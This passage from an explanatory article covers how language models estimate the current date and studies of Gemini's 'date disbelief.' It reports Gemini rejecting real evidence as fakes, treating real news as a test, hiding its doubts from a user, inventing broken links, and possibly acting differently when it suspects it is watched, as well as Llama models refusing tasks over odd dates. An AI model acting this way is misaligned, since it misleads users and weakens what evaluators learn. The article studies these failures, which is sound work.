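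Guessing a date that is too early is probably the worse mistake in most uses of a chatbot, because it leads to outdated answers, whereas guessing too late often leads only to an unnecessary search. Guessing too late is sometimes worse, for example when the chatbot tells someone they have missed a deadline that they could still meet.

These consequences should affect what the model says or does, but its probabilities should stay at 65% and 35%. If it shifted them toward later dates to be safe, it would be poorly calibrated, and it would count the same caution twice when it then weighed the consequences of a decision.

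### Predicting a lifetime from an age

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last when its age is the only thing known about it. Gott assumed that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in its lifetime. If f is the fraction of the lifetime that has already passed, then

remaining life = age × (1 − f) / f

There is a 50% chance that f, the fraction of the total lifetime already elapsed, lies between one quarter and three quarters, in which case the remaining life is between a third of the age and three times the age. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. By this rule, it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

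Someone who knows the date could apply this rule to a language model. At the end of November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was two months old, so by this rule it had a 50% chance of lasting between 20 days and six months more. It lasted another twelve months. One miss doesn't refute a 50% range, but a developer's published plans are usually better evidence than age alone. For example, Anthropic lists an earliest retirement date for each of its active models, and for Claude Opus 5 that date is a year after release.

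The model itself can't use the rule this way, because its age is what it is trying to estimate. It could instead start from an expected lifetime of 18 months. If every moment in that lifetime is equally likely, its average age is nine months and its average staleness gap is fifteen, the same result as counting every day equally. Gott's assumption adds no information about when people use the model, and choosing a random question instead of a random moment gives the original 7.2 months again. Without an expected lifetime, the rule determines neither the model's age nor its remaining lifetime, since it predicts about one more month for a model that is one month old and about sixteen more for one that is sixteen months old.

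## Revising the estimate from clues in the context

A model can make a starting estimate of the date from release habits and usage patterns, but most conversations also contain a clue. This may be a full date in the system prompt or only a mention of a product absent from its training data. The model can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to revise its estimate given that clue.

### One unfamiliar name

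In odds form, the rule compares two possible dates, A and B, after a clue E turns up:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E given A) / P(E given B)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the clue is at date A than at date B. If the clue is equally probable at both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Take the model from the worked example, which starts with 50%, 30% and 20% for its three half-years of service. A user asks it to compare some phones, and it doesn't recognize one of the names. Suppose this would happen in 20% of such conversations in the first half-year, 50% in the second and 80% in the third. (The first figure isn't zero because a model can easily miss a phone that came out just before its data end.)

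The prior odds of the third half-year over the first are 20 to 50, or 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the posterior odds are 1.6. The probability of each of the three periods is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products, 0.41.

| Period | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to September 2026 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 24% |
| October 2026 to March 2027 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 37% |
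| April to September 2027 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 39% |

Half of the middle period falls in 2026 and half in 2027, so the probability of 2026 drops from 65% to 43% and the probability of 2027 rises from 35% to 57%. The mean staleness gap grows from 13.2 to 15.9 months. One name has made 2027 the most likely year, but the model should still treat that as far from certain.

The absence of recent material is usually weak evidence. Suppose the user wants help with a poem, and the chance of seeing nothing newer than the training data is 97%, 96% and 95% in the three periods. The estimate then barely changes, to 50.4%, 29.9% and 19.7%. The absence matters only when the model should expect recent material to come up. In the conversation about phones, the chance of seeing no unfamiliar name would be 80%, 50% and 20%, and the probability of the first half-year would rise to 68%.

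### What each kind of clue supports

| Clue | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the system prompt | Usually the exact date | Someone may have typed it once and never updated it |
| Clock tool | The exact date and time | The machine's clock may be wrong |
| Search results | A date no earlier than the newest genuine page | The search may return only old pages |
| File timestamp | A date no earlier than the timestamp | A wrong clock may have produced it |
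| Software version | A date no earlier than that version's release | People run old versions for years |
| Name of an unfamiliar AI model | Probably a date after the training data end | The name may be older but obscure, or invented |
| User's statement | Usually the exact date | The user may mistype it, joke or write fiction |

Search results, file timestamps, software versions and genuine dated documents set an earliest possible date. If a user pastes in a real invoice issued on 1 January 2027, every earlier date has a likelihood of zero. Only half of the middle period remains possible, so the remaining weights are 15 for January to March 2027 and 20 for April to September 2027, or 43% and 57%.

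That calculation assumes people are equally likely to share the invoice at any later time, but people mostly deal with invoices when they are new. If sharing it is three times as likely before the end of March as afterward, the weights become 45 and 20, and the probability of January to March rises to 69%. So a dated document rules out all earlier dates and often makes the following weeks the best guess.

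However, the kind of date matters. *TimelyRAG* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions from collections of changing documents, distinguishes the time someone added a document to the database from the times mentioned in the document. Only the time it was added sets an earliest date for the present, because the text may mention a meeting that hasn't happened yet.

A dated fact must also be newer than the training data to rule out any possible current dates. Willison noted that Anthropic's system prompt for Claude 4.6 mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 has training data up to August 2025, so this reminder couldn't help it date the conversation, though it may have helped it name the president.

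Version numbers work best when releases are regular. If a program gets a new version every three months and the model's training data includes version 12, from June 2025, then version 16 in a log suggests the date is June 2026 or later. A model's own name doesn't help estimate elapsed deployment time. The name may not appear in its training data, but it is in the system prompt throughout deployment, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The name of the model's successor would be a much better clue.

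Search agents sometimes mistake the date of an event they find for the current date, when it is only the earliest the current date could be. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 320 questions whose answers keep changing, with the exact time given in the system prompt. One question, asked in January 2026, was about exhibitions starting "this month" in a city that the agent had to identify from an event in October 2025. The agent found the event and then looked for exhibitions in October 2025. Mistakes about time, including this kind, made up 20% of the failures.

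Zhou and colleagues then warned the agents to prioritize the current time over any date they retrieved. Accuracy on the questions that had caused this confusion was 40.4%, compared with 40.2% five days earlier without the warning. They took the 40.4% as confirmation of their diagnosis, but a separate test on one model is more convincing because only the prompt changed. Telling that model to distinguish retrieved dates from the present raised its accuracy slightly, from 28.2% to 30.6%.

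### Clues that share a source

Suppose the model searches for the unfamiliar phone and finds three pages that copy the same press release. If it multiplies by the likelihoods once for each page, the probabilities of the three periods become 3%, 26% and 71%. The correct figures are still 24%, 37% and 39%, because the copies add no new evidence.

For two clues, the rule is

P(E₁ and E₂ given t) = P(E₁ given t) × P(E₂ given t and E₁)

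The last factor is the probability of the second clue given the first. If the second page is a copy of the first, this factor is about the same for every date t, so it cancels out. Multiplying the separate likelihoods is correct only when the clues are independent given the date.

Dates that come from the same clock cause the same problem. A tool reading, a file timestamp and a date in the system prompt may all come from one machine. If its clock is wrong 2% of the time, three matching dates still leave a 2% chance of error, whereas three independent clocks would all be wrong only 0.0008% of the time. Search results can also depend on the model's own guess, as when a coding assistant adds "2024" to its query because it assumes that is the current year.

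### How far to trust a stated date

Software often inserts a date that the user never sees. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's web and mobile apps give Claude the date in a system prompt at the start of every conversation, but this prompt doesn't apply when programmers call the model directly. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 had access to the date even when they left the system prompt empty, because OpenAI's servers had added it.

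Most inserted dates are probably right, but some are outdated. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) examined chat templates, the code that arranges messages into a model's input. The Llama 3.1 template inserts 26 July 2024 unless other software supplies a date, and the researchers found that default in a public leaderboard's records of a test run on 27 September 2024. A testing program from OpenAI has 1 April 2024 written into two of its prompts.

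If a leftover date is wrong, it is too early. Suppose the example model's system prompt contains "September 2026", and that 90% of such lines come from a working clock while 10% are leftovers, equally likely to have been written in any month since release. September's prior probability is 50%/6 = 8.3%. Its weight after the model reads the line is 8.3% × (0.9 + 0.1/6) = 7.6%, while all the later months together get about 0.5%. The model should therefore be about 94% confident that it is September and put the remaining 6% on later months. If it then finds a genuine file from December 2026, the line must be a leftover, and the probability of September drops to zero.

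Caching can leave two dates in one context. Providers save computing costs by reusing work on the unchanged beginning of a prompt. According to gu-log's *Inside Claude Code's Prompt Caching* (2026), this is why Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code keeps the old date in the system prompt when the day changes and puts the new one in a later message. A model that gave the system prompt priority over later messages would use the wrong date.

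Delays can also make an accurate timestamp the wrong one for interpreting a user's message. tianpan.co's *The Five Definitions of 'Now' Inside Your LLM Prompt* describes a request that waits two days in a queue before the software fills in today's date. The date is correct when the model reads it, but the user's "yesterday" means the day before they sent the message. The post recommends recording when the user sent the message and giving the model that time as well.

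Typing errors are easier to catch when the date includes a weekday. A calendar date moves forward by one or two weekdays each year, so "Saturday, May 9" fits 2026 but not 2025 or 2027. Some errors are obvious without a weekday. Zahran and colleagues gave a small Llama model 1 July 1963 as the current date, and its output objected that this was before the birth of the computer. Computers existed by 1963, but the objection to the date was still justified because the model's training data end 60 years later.

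When a task sets a fictional date, a model should use that date for the task and estimate the real date separately. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, sets the current time at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, and *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) still used the same date and time more than two years later. A model with training data from 2025 can tell that this isn't the real date, but it should still use it to work out whether a customer booked a flight within the past 24 hours, since the bookings belong to the same fictional world.

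Someone may also deliberately give a false date, so a model should look for independent evidence of the date before relaxing an important restriction because of it.

### Dates that models read but do not use

Even a correct date may have little effect on the answer. *ViAdminShift* gave models a date after Vietnam's July 2025 reform and asked which province an old address belongs to. All the models knew about the reform. Ten of 12 still named only the old province in 68–100% of their answers when the date was in the system prompt and step-by-step reasoning was turned off. The date worked far better when it was in the question. With reasoning turned on and the words "as of" before the date, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone.

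The same experiment offered six models a clock tool, again without reasoning. Five never called it unless told to. GPT-6-Luna called it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time. So access to a clock solves only part of the problem, because the model also has to connect the reading to the question. Similarly, van Adrichem and colleagues found that a year in the system prompt changes the year a model states much more than it changes the tenses the model uses.

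The date a model is given can also change its answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues varied only the date given to nine models, and accuracy on school mathematics problems changed by as much as 14 percentage points. No date was consistently better. Zahran and colleagues found that moving the date by a single day typically switched about 4% of answers between right and wrong. These changes look like noise, so a model that answers differently when the date changes hasn't necessarily reasoned about the date.

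### Phelps's exercise

In May 2026 Steve Phelps asked the web versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 what they could infer about the present from one conversation. He then ran Opus 4.7 again in Claude Code. He published the replies under the name sphelps in *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*.

Phelps told each model to treat the conversation as its only sample of the world after its training cutoff. For every inference, the model had to state a specific claim, name the evidence and rate its confidence. It also had to label the inference "ordinary" if anyone with the same evidence could draw it, or "anthropic" (unrelated to the company) if it depended on the model's own position as an observer. Finally, among the inferences its training data couldn't have supplied, each model identified the one it rated with the most confidence.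 It also named the one inference, of any kind, that it would choose to check.

Every context gave the date as 9 May 2026, so none of the models had to work it out, but they treated it differently. GPT-5.5 was very confident that its environment gave this date, which is a weaker claim than that the date was correct. Opus 4.7 on the web was highly confident that the prompt gave this date and slightly less confident that the date was real, since it might be in a test with a frozen date.

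In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 combined the date with its stated cutoff of January 2026. It inferred a staleness gap of roughly four months and a release within that period. This reasoning is sound, and it limits the elapsed deployment time to the same few months. But the web version's prompt put the cutoff at the end of January, which makes the gap only a little over three months. The web version also used the digits in Claude Haiku 4.5's identifier to date that model's release to around 1 October 2025, which is a reasonable guess if Anthropic's identifiers closely follow release dates.

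Opus 4.7 produced lists of inferences with little overlap on the web and in Claude Code, although the weights were the same. On the web, the model drew mostly on its system prompt, which listed products and rules. In Claude Code, it also used the user's files, the available tools and the operating system. The kernel there was Linux 7.0, but the version the model recalled was around 6.13, so it inferred with medium confidence that Linux had reached version 7. Linux 6.13 came out in January 2025, so the model's information about Linux was a year behind its stated cutoff.

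The two versions also chose different inferences to check. The web version chose the date because almost everything else on its list depended on trusting the system prompt. This is the problem of shared sources again, and the model's choice accounted for it. The Claude Code version chose the Linux version because a single piece of text from one computer might reflect a custom build.

Four transcripts can't show how reliably models do this. Phelps ran each setup once and acknowledges having no direct evidence that the models reported their system prompts accurately. The contexts may also have contained errors, since ChatGPT and Claude placed him in London while Gemini placed him in Loughborough, in a different part of England. Because every model received the date, the exercise can't show whether any of them could have estimated it from the other clues.

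### Larger tests of dating from clues

The most controlled test is in Wang and Dong's *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (2026). They generated 600 puzzles, each with one to six correct dates, and gave them to 13 models from 2025. The clues included historical events, presidents in office, weekdays and Chinese zodiac years. Each clue either allows or excludes a date, so solving a puzzle amounts to applying Bayes' rule with likelihoods of only 0 and 1.

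Without tools, GPT-5 found the exact set of dates in 55.3% of the puzzles, and no other model reached 37%. When Wang and Dong replaced the events and other indirect clues with explicit dates, GPT-5 reached 84.7%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in remembering when things happened rather than in combining the clues. Web search helped, but models nearly always did best when given explicit dates. Newer models would probably score higher.

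Undated text on a familiar subject can be a poor clue to the date. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) gave GPT-4o currency headlines from 1996 to 2024 and asked for the year of each. Its guesses were distributed across the years very differently from the true dates, so many must have been wrong, although this comparison can't show how many were right. *Time-R1* (2025) includes a similar task, in which a model dates a news event to the month from its headline and a short summary. The instructions require one month even when the information is ambiguous, so the answers can't show whether the model's uncertainty is well calibrated.

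All three tests concern dates in the past. Estimating the present date is harder in one respect, because it usually falls after the training data ends, so the model can't recall what was happening then. A direct test would remove every stated date from real conversations, leave the other clues in place, and score the probabilities the model gives to each possible month.

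## When a model rejects the correct date

Some models refuse to accept that the date is later than they supposed, even when they have plenty of correct evidence. The best-known case of this date disbelief involves Google's Gemini 3. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, tried the model on 17 November 2025, the day before its release, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025).

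Gemini refused to believe that it was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed supposed giveaways in real Wikipedia entries and Google image search thumbnails. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini searched the web and accepted that he had been right. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model, *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* (2025), includes Karpathy's account.

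Gemini's training data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. The staleness gap was therefore about eleven months, slightly less than the 13.2-month average in the worked example, so the true date should not have surprised the model. Karpathy thought he might have had an early version with an outdated system prompt. An old date in the prompt would have justified some initial doubt, but hardly the rejection of so much evidence afterward.

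Search may have worked because its results didn't come from Karpathy. A prankster could have faked every article and image Karpathy supplied, so Gemini could treat them all as suspect for the same reason. Other users found that it could also treat search results as suspect.

### Doubts that users do not see

In the same month, Alice Blair reported similar behavior on the forum LessWrong, in a post that Mowshowitz summarizes. She had asked Gemini 3 to edit her newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but in its reasoning the model treated that date as the future and the newsletter as fiction. It also doubted that GPT-5 existed, although OpenAI had released it in August. It then returned the edits without mentioning any of this.

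Blair could see the doubts because Google shows a lightly summarized version of the model's reasoning. The wording may not be exactly the model's, but the same theme appears in many of these summaries.

Three months later, the blogger Jeff Kaufman published more examples in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026). Gemini had searched the web for each answer and found real news.

| Question | How Gemini explained what it found |
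|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | Satire or an alternate reality |
| Which language models are at the frontier? | Speculation about future models |
| Did the vice president host *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House? | A simulation, set up to test it |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | Fiction, a request for predictions or a wrong system clock |

Gemini still answered the first question correctly, naming Pete Hegseth. In its reasoning on the third, it treated the current time given in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that someone was testing it. But chat applications routinely include the date in the prompt during ordinary use, so a correct date there is not evidence of a test.

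Kaufman picked these examples to illustrate a problem, so they can't establish how common it is. However, the question about the Department of War was the first he thought to try for the post. Another user, who ran Gemini in the code editor Cursor, told Blair's readers that it doubted the date in a substantial fraction of sessions, sometimes even after a web search.

### Strong evidence and a stubborn prior

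Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so even strong evidence may not overcome a sufficiently lopsided prior. Suppose a model puts the odds that it is a later year than it assumes at 1 to 999. It then reads a document that is 100 times likelier to turn up if the later year is correct:

posterior odds = 1/999 × 100 = 100/999, or about 0.1

The model is now only 9% confident in the later year. If it had started at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the same document would have raised the odds to 900 to 1, making it 99.9% confident. In both cases, the model reads the evidence and multiplies correctly.

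A prior of 1 in 1,000 is badly wrong for a deployed model. Because of the release lag, a model whose training data ends in December 2024 will rarely, if ever, serve a user in 2024.

A strong prior doesn't fully explain Karpathy's experience, though. A second document, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise the odds to 10,000/999, a probability of 91%. A third would raise the probability to 99.9%. Karpathy supplied a series of articles and images, so the model must also have had some way of dismissing them together.

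### An explanation that fits any evidence

A model can explain evidence of a later date as a test or a trick. Suppose it considers three possibilities: ordinary use in the year it assumes, a test in that year with fake documents from the future, and ordinary use in a later year. It gives the test a prior probability of 5% and the later year 0.1%. Each document that appears to come from the later year is 100 times more likely under either of the last two possibilities than under the first.

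| Possibility | Before any evidence | After one document | After two | After very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed year, ordinary use | 94.9% | 15.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Assumed year, test | 5.0% | 82.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Later year, ordinary use | 0.1% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The documents rule out ordinary use in the assumed year, but nearly all of its probability goes to the test. The odds between the two remaining explanations follow

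odds of later year over test = prior odds × P(evidence given later year) / P(evidence given test)

If a tester could fake any evidence the real world might contain, and would be just as likely to present it, the last ratio is always 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 50 however many articles the user produces. Satire, fiction and a user's elaborate joke can have the same effect.

Only evidence that a tester would struggle to fake can change these odds. If the model rates a set of web search results as 100 times more likely in a real later year than in a test, the odds rise from 1:50 to 2:1, and it becomes 67% confident in the later year. That could be what happened when Karpathy turned on search. If the model instead assumes that the tester also controls the search tool, the results are equally likely in both cases, so the odds stay at 1:50.

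Blair reported that Gemini would often search the web to find out if it was in a simulation, and that the results often made it more confident that it was. Probability theory limits how far this can go. Before a search, a model's confidence should equal its average confidence after all the results it might get, weighted by how likely each is:

P(simulation) = sum of P(result) × P(simulation given result)

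If some possible results of a check would make a model more suspicious of the date, others must make it less suspicious. A model that would become more suspicious whatever it found is therefore not following Bayes' rule, even if each step in its reasoning seems careful.

The main fault in the example is the tiny prior for the later year. With a sensible prior for the date, suspecting a test does little harm. If the test stays at 5%, but the later year gets 90% and ordinary use in the assumed year gets the remaining 5%, then after one document the probability of the later year is 94.7% and that of the test is 5.3%.

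The calculation also assumes that every test takes place in the year the model expects, as Gemini seems to have done. Real tests of a finished model take place after its training data end. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used testing programs and leaderboards, and none sets a fixed date by default. When the software takes the date from the computer's clock, the model gets the real date. If a test contains a leftover date, that date is normally too early. So a model could be right that someone is testing it and still have no good reason to reject a date later than it expected.

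### Swapping the example answers

In 2026, a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models investigated where Gemini's date disbelief comes from. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* addresses a practical problem: developers who delete examples of bad behavior from the fine-tuning data often find that the model behaves badly anyway. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers.)

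The team gave models 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026. An automated grader then checked whether the model expressed doubt in its reply or reasoning that it was 2026. The team called this date confusion, which is broader than date disbelief because it counts a passing doubt even if the model goes on to accept the date.

Gemini 3 Flash showed the behavior after fine-tuning on Google's data. Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo2, didn't show it after fine-tuning on its own data. The two models differ in their pre-training, fine-tuning prompts and example answers, and any of these could explain the different results.

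To separate them, the researchers took the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned several copies on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data. One copy learned from the answers in that data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Other copies learned from answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. Date confusion persisted with Gemini's answers but not with the others. Because the copies had the same pre-training and prompts, the answers must have made the difference.

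The researchers also mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's at random. Date confusion rose smoothly as the share of Gemini answers grew, with no apparent threshold.

To find the examples that mattered most, the team then identified the 734 of the 10,000 cases (about 7%) in which either Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. They tried replacing only those answers and also tried deleting those prompts.

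| The 734 date prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Almost no change from Olmo's answers throughout |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Almost no change from Gemini's answers throughout |

Training a model on Gemini's answers to the date prompts was enough to make it reject the correct date, and using Olmo's answers to the same prompts prevented this. A model trained without those prompts, but with thousands of Gemini's answers on other subjects, still became confused about dates.

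Deletion may leave the model without guidance on how to treat dates, so that it infers this from the other examples, while replacement gives it hundreds of examples of handling dates normally. Google DeepMind similarly suggests that date confusion comes mostly from the date prompts but fits Gemini's overall character well enough to appear without them. Alternatively, milder versions of the same attitude may remain in the other answers. Those answers probably contain few explicit doubts about the date, because the team deleted every example in which the grader had found any mention of one.

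### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment provides good causal evidence about example answers, but it can't show why Gemini 3.1 Pro doubts dates. An old default year probably isn't enough to explain it. DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B both came out in early 2025 and probably had training data at least as old as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, yet their answers didn't pass on the behavior. How the example answers handle an unexpected date may matter more than their default year.

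The results also make subliminal learning an unlikely explanation. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's answers on unrelated subjects. This is thought to require that both models have the same starting weights, but Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had different ones.

Blair suspected that Gemini had learned to expect a test everywhere because Google had trained it too heavily on tests using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. A companion study, Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, provides evidence against the simplest version of this idea. It compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash with versions that had only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. The two sets of versions scored similarly on a range of safety tests, including one that measured how often a model recognized a test. Reinforcement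 learning late in training therefore doesn't seem necessary for most such behavior in Gemini.

In 2,327 cases in the answer-swapping experiment, one of the two answers mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Swapping those answers affected date confusion no more than expected from swapping the same number at random, so date confusion doesn't seem to depend especially on examples that mention simulations.

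Neither result rules out the possibility that Blair's explanation holds for an earlier model. Reinforcement learning could have given one model the behavior, and later models could have learned it from that model's answers. Google DeepMind notes that a behavior is easier to pass on once a teacher model has it.

It would also help to repeat the swap on Google's own fine-tuning prompts, which the team hasn't tried. The team used Olmo's prompts, and another trait it studied, the expression of negative emotion, depended more on the choice of prompts than on who wrote the answers. The companion study also warns against applying its findings to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

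### Date disbelief in other models

The experiments with Kimi and GLM suggest that Gemini is unusually prone to date confusion, but it may not be unique. A reader who commented on the Google DeepMind post ran a quick test on two of Google's Gemma models and on Qwen3.5-27B. The Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than Qwen did. The reader didn't have the team's 800 prompts, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they make it less likely that the problem is confined to Google's models.

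Llama models sometimes object to a date instead of doing the task. Zahran and colleagues searched for dates that would change models' answers the most. A date in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of general-knowledge questions from 70.8% to 34.3%. In a smaller Llama model, refusals made up 61% of the answers that went from right to wrong on two tests. The refusals often included objections that the date was far from the model's stated cutoff of December 2023.

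The stated cutoff seems to contribute to the effect. Dates in 1941 and 1963 hurt the smaller model's performance, but most of the damage disappeared when the researchers moved the stated cutoff to before those dates. The order of the date and the cutoff can't alone explain the effect, because a stated cutoff in the year 3000 also removed about half of the damage, even though both dates still came before it.

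These models rejected a false date, and a model is right to doubt that it is the year 3846. Their mistake was to let that doubt stop them from answering questions unrelated to the date. The four models from other developers also had a cutoff in their prompts but showed no such loss from refusals. No date from 2024 to 2026 that the researchers tried caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of the six models.

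### Wasted effort and wrong answers

Kaufman found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, so the most common problem may be wasted computation. The model used many tokens building scenarios in which the news was hypothetical, which makes users wait longer for a response and usually costs programmers money.

Rejecting the date can also make the answer worse. Gemini decided to edit Blair's newsletter for flow, clarity and internal consistency, which would be reasonable for a short story. Nonfiction also needs fact-checking, but a model that has classified real events as invented has little reason to do it, and Blair would not have known from the reply that anything was missing.

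In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, reports that Gemini offered to add references for some statements about a war while converting the user's website to a new format. Every link it added led to a missing page, and the model then gave reasons for treating 2026 as the future. The ordinary Gemini website found several good, current links for the same request.

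The disbelief may have contributed, since a model that places an event in the future has no reason to look for real pages about it. But Gemini 3 Pro also had a general tendency to make things up. In a test of factual knowledge that Mowshowitz cites, when it didn't give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time rather than declining to answer. The figure for Claude 4.5 Haiku was 26%. That tendency could have produced the false links, and the model could have added the story about 2026 afterward to excuse them.

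A model that thinks someone is testing it may also do what it expects the tester to want. When Kaufman asked about the surprising events of 2026, Gemini planned to write a forecast in the style of current news. A reader could not have told which events had happened and which the model had predicted. When Kaufman asked about the vice president, the same suspicion led to a much safer plan, which was to treat the search results as current reality.

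The effect on behavior could be more serious. A model might behave especially well because it expects a tester to be watching, so developers would learn little about how it acts otherwise. Or it might be careless because it thinks the people and files it is dealing with aren't real. During a casual coding task, Gemini estimated the chance that it was in an evaluation at between 10% and 65%, according to Blair. Those are large probabilities for ordinary work, although an estimate that a model gives on request may not reflect what drives its behavior.

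Models can also apply this kind of explanation to things other than dates. Another reader of the Google DeepMind post described Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior in AI Village, a public project in which AI agents do tasks on computers. The model had become convinced that an intelligent adversary was manipulating its environment and wrote a manifesto about this. An agent is unlikely to find an ordinary bug if it blames every fault on an adversary.

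### Reasons for some suspicion

A model shouldn't believe every date or news story it reads, since tests and fiction can contain false dates and people sometimes give a false date to get around a rule.

Models are poor at telling fabricated news from genuine news by reading it. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked models whether news passages were fabricated. The models flagged nearly all the invented articles, but also nearly half of the genuine news from after their training data ended.

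A model's judgment that an article is fabricated is weak evidence that it is. Suppose 5 of every 100 articles are fabricated, and a model flags all 5 along with half of the 95 genuine ones. On average, only 5 of the 52.5 articles it flags, or 9.5%, are fabricated.

A model can doubt a news story without doubting its date. Someone who invents a story to influence readers in June 2026 will normally date it June 2026, because readers would distrust an article dated in the future. Gemini went wrong by treating an unlikely event, such as a vice president hosting a talk show, as a sign that the whole year was fictional.

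A model should expect to see unfamiliar products and politicians a year after its training data end, so they are only weak evidence that it is being tested. A contradiction, such as a weekday that doesn't match the date, is better grounds for doubt.

### Acting on a date despite some doubt

A model can use the stated date without first determining whether it is in a test, because the task usually calls for an answer based on that date, whether the date is real or fictional.

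The doubt matters when acting on a false date would do real damage. Let p be the probability that the date is correct, B the benefit of acting on it if it is, and H the harm of acting on it if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

A model that is 95% confident in the date should act on it unless the harm of being wrong is more than 19 times the benefit of being right. Summarizing a document falls far below that limit. Deleting a company's records once they are seven years old might exceed it, because a clock that is a year fast would cause the model to delete records that are only six years old. Before deleting anything, the model should check the date against a source that doesn't depend on the same clock, or ask someone if it can't.

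In Blair's case, the model could have noted that the system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, that its training data seemed to end about a year earlier, and that it should therefore expect to read about models it didn't know. It could then have edited the newsletter as nonfiction and looked up any claims it needed to check. It wouldn't have needed to mention a small chance that the date was false. If Blair had asked whether the date was certain, the model should have said that it came from the system prompt and was probably right.

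## Keeping track of time within a conversation or task

A model that accepts the correct date can still lose track of time when the user leaves a conversation and returns later. Suppose a user checks train times with an assistant at 8 a.m. and comes back at 6 p.m. to ask which train to catch. The software resends the whole conversation to the model with the new question at the end, but without timestamps, nothing in it shows the ten-hour gap.

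Models register the order of tokens because they take account of each token's position in the text. But as Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) note in *ChronoState*, position doesn't show when a token was written. A model also can't tell how long its own writing takes. Garikaparthi (2026) writes in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 8 seconds over a network and 20 seconds on a home computer, with no difference visible to the model.

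Timestamps on messages and tool results give the model an external clock. It needs two of them to measure an interval, so calling a clock tool now doesn't help if nobody recorded when the earlier message arrived. An interval is easier to get right than a date, though. If a computer's clock is a year slow, both timestamps are a year too early and the difference between them is still correct. (This fails if the timestamps come from different clocks, or from different time zones without labels.)

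### Whether to check again

An agent deciding whether to reuse an earlier tool result needs to know how long ago it got that result. If it reuses results too readily, it gives outdated answers, and if it checks too often, it wastes time and money. *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test of this decision called TicToc. (A different Cheng co-wrote *Dated Data*.) An expanded version of the paper appeared in July 2026 as *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*.

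TicToc now has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. GPT-4o wrote the conversations, and the researchers filtered them by machine and by hand. Each one includes a tool result and ends with a question that the result could answer if it is still accurate. Every conversation has three possible pauses before that question. The table shows the average pauses.

| How fast the facts change | Examples | Short | Medium | Long |
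|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Tax brackets, airport codes | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately | Weather forecasts, hotel rooms | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Quickly | Share orders, live scores | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

Students and paid online workers then judged whether the assistant should answer directly or call the tool again. Each pairing of conversation and pause received at least five judgments. The researchers threw out submissions from people who repeatedly wanted another tool call after a short pause but not after a longer one.

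The normalized alignment rate measures how well a model's decisions match these judgments. Let A be how often the model calls the tool when people wanted a new check, and B how often it calls the tool when people were happy to reuse the old result. Then

normalized alignment rate = ½ × (A + 1 − B)

A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, and so does one that never calls it or decides at random.

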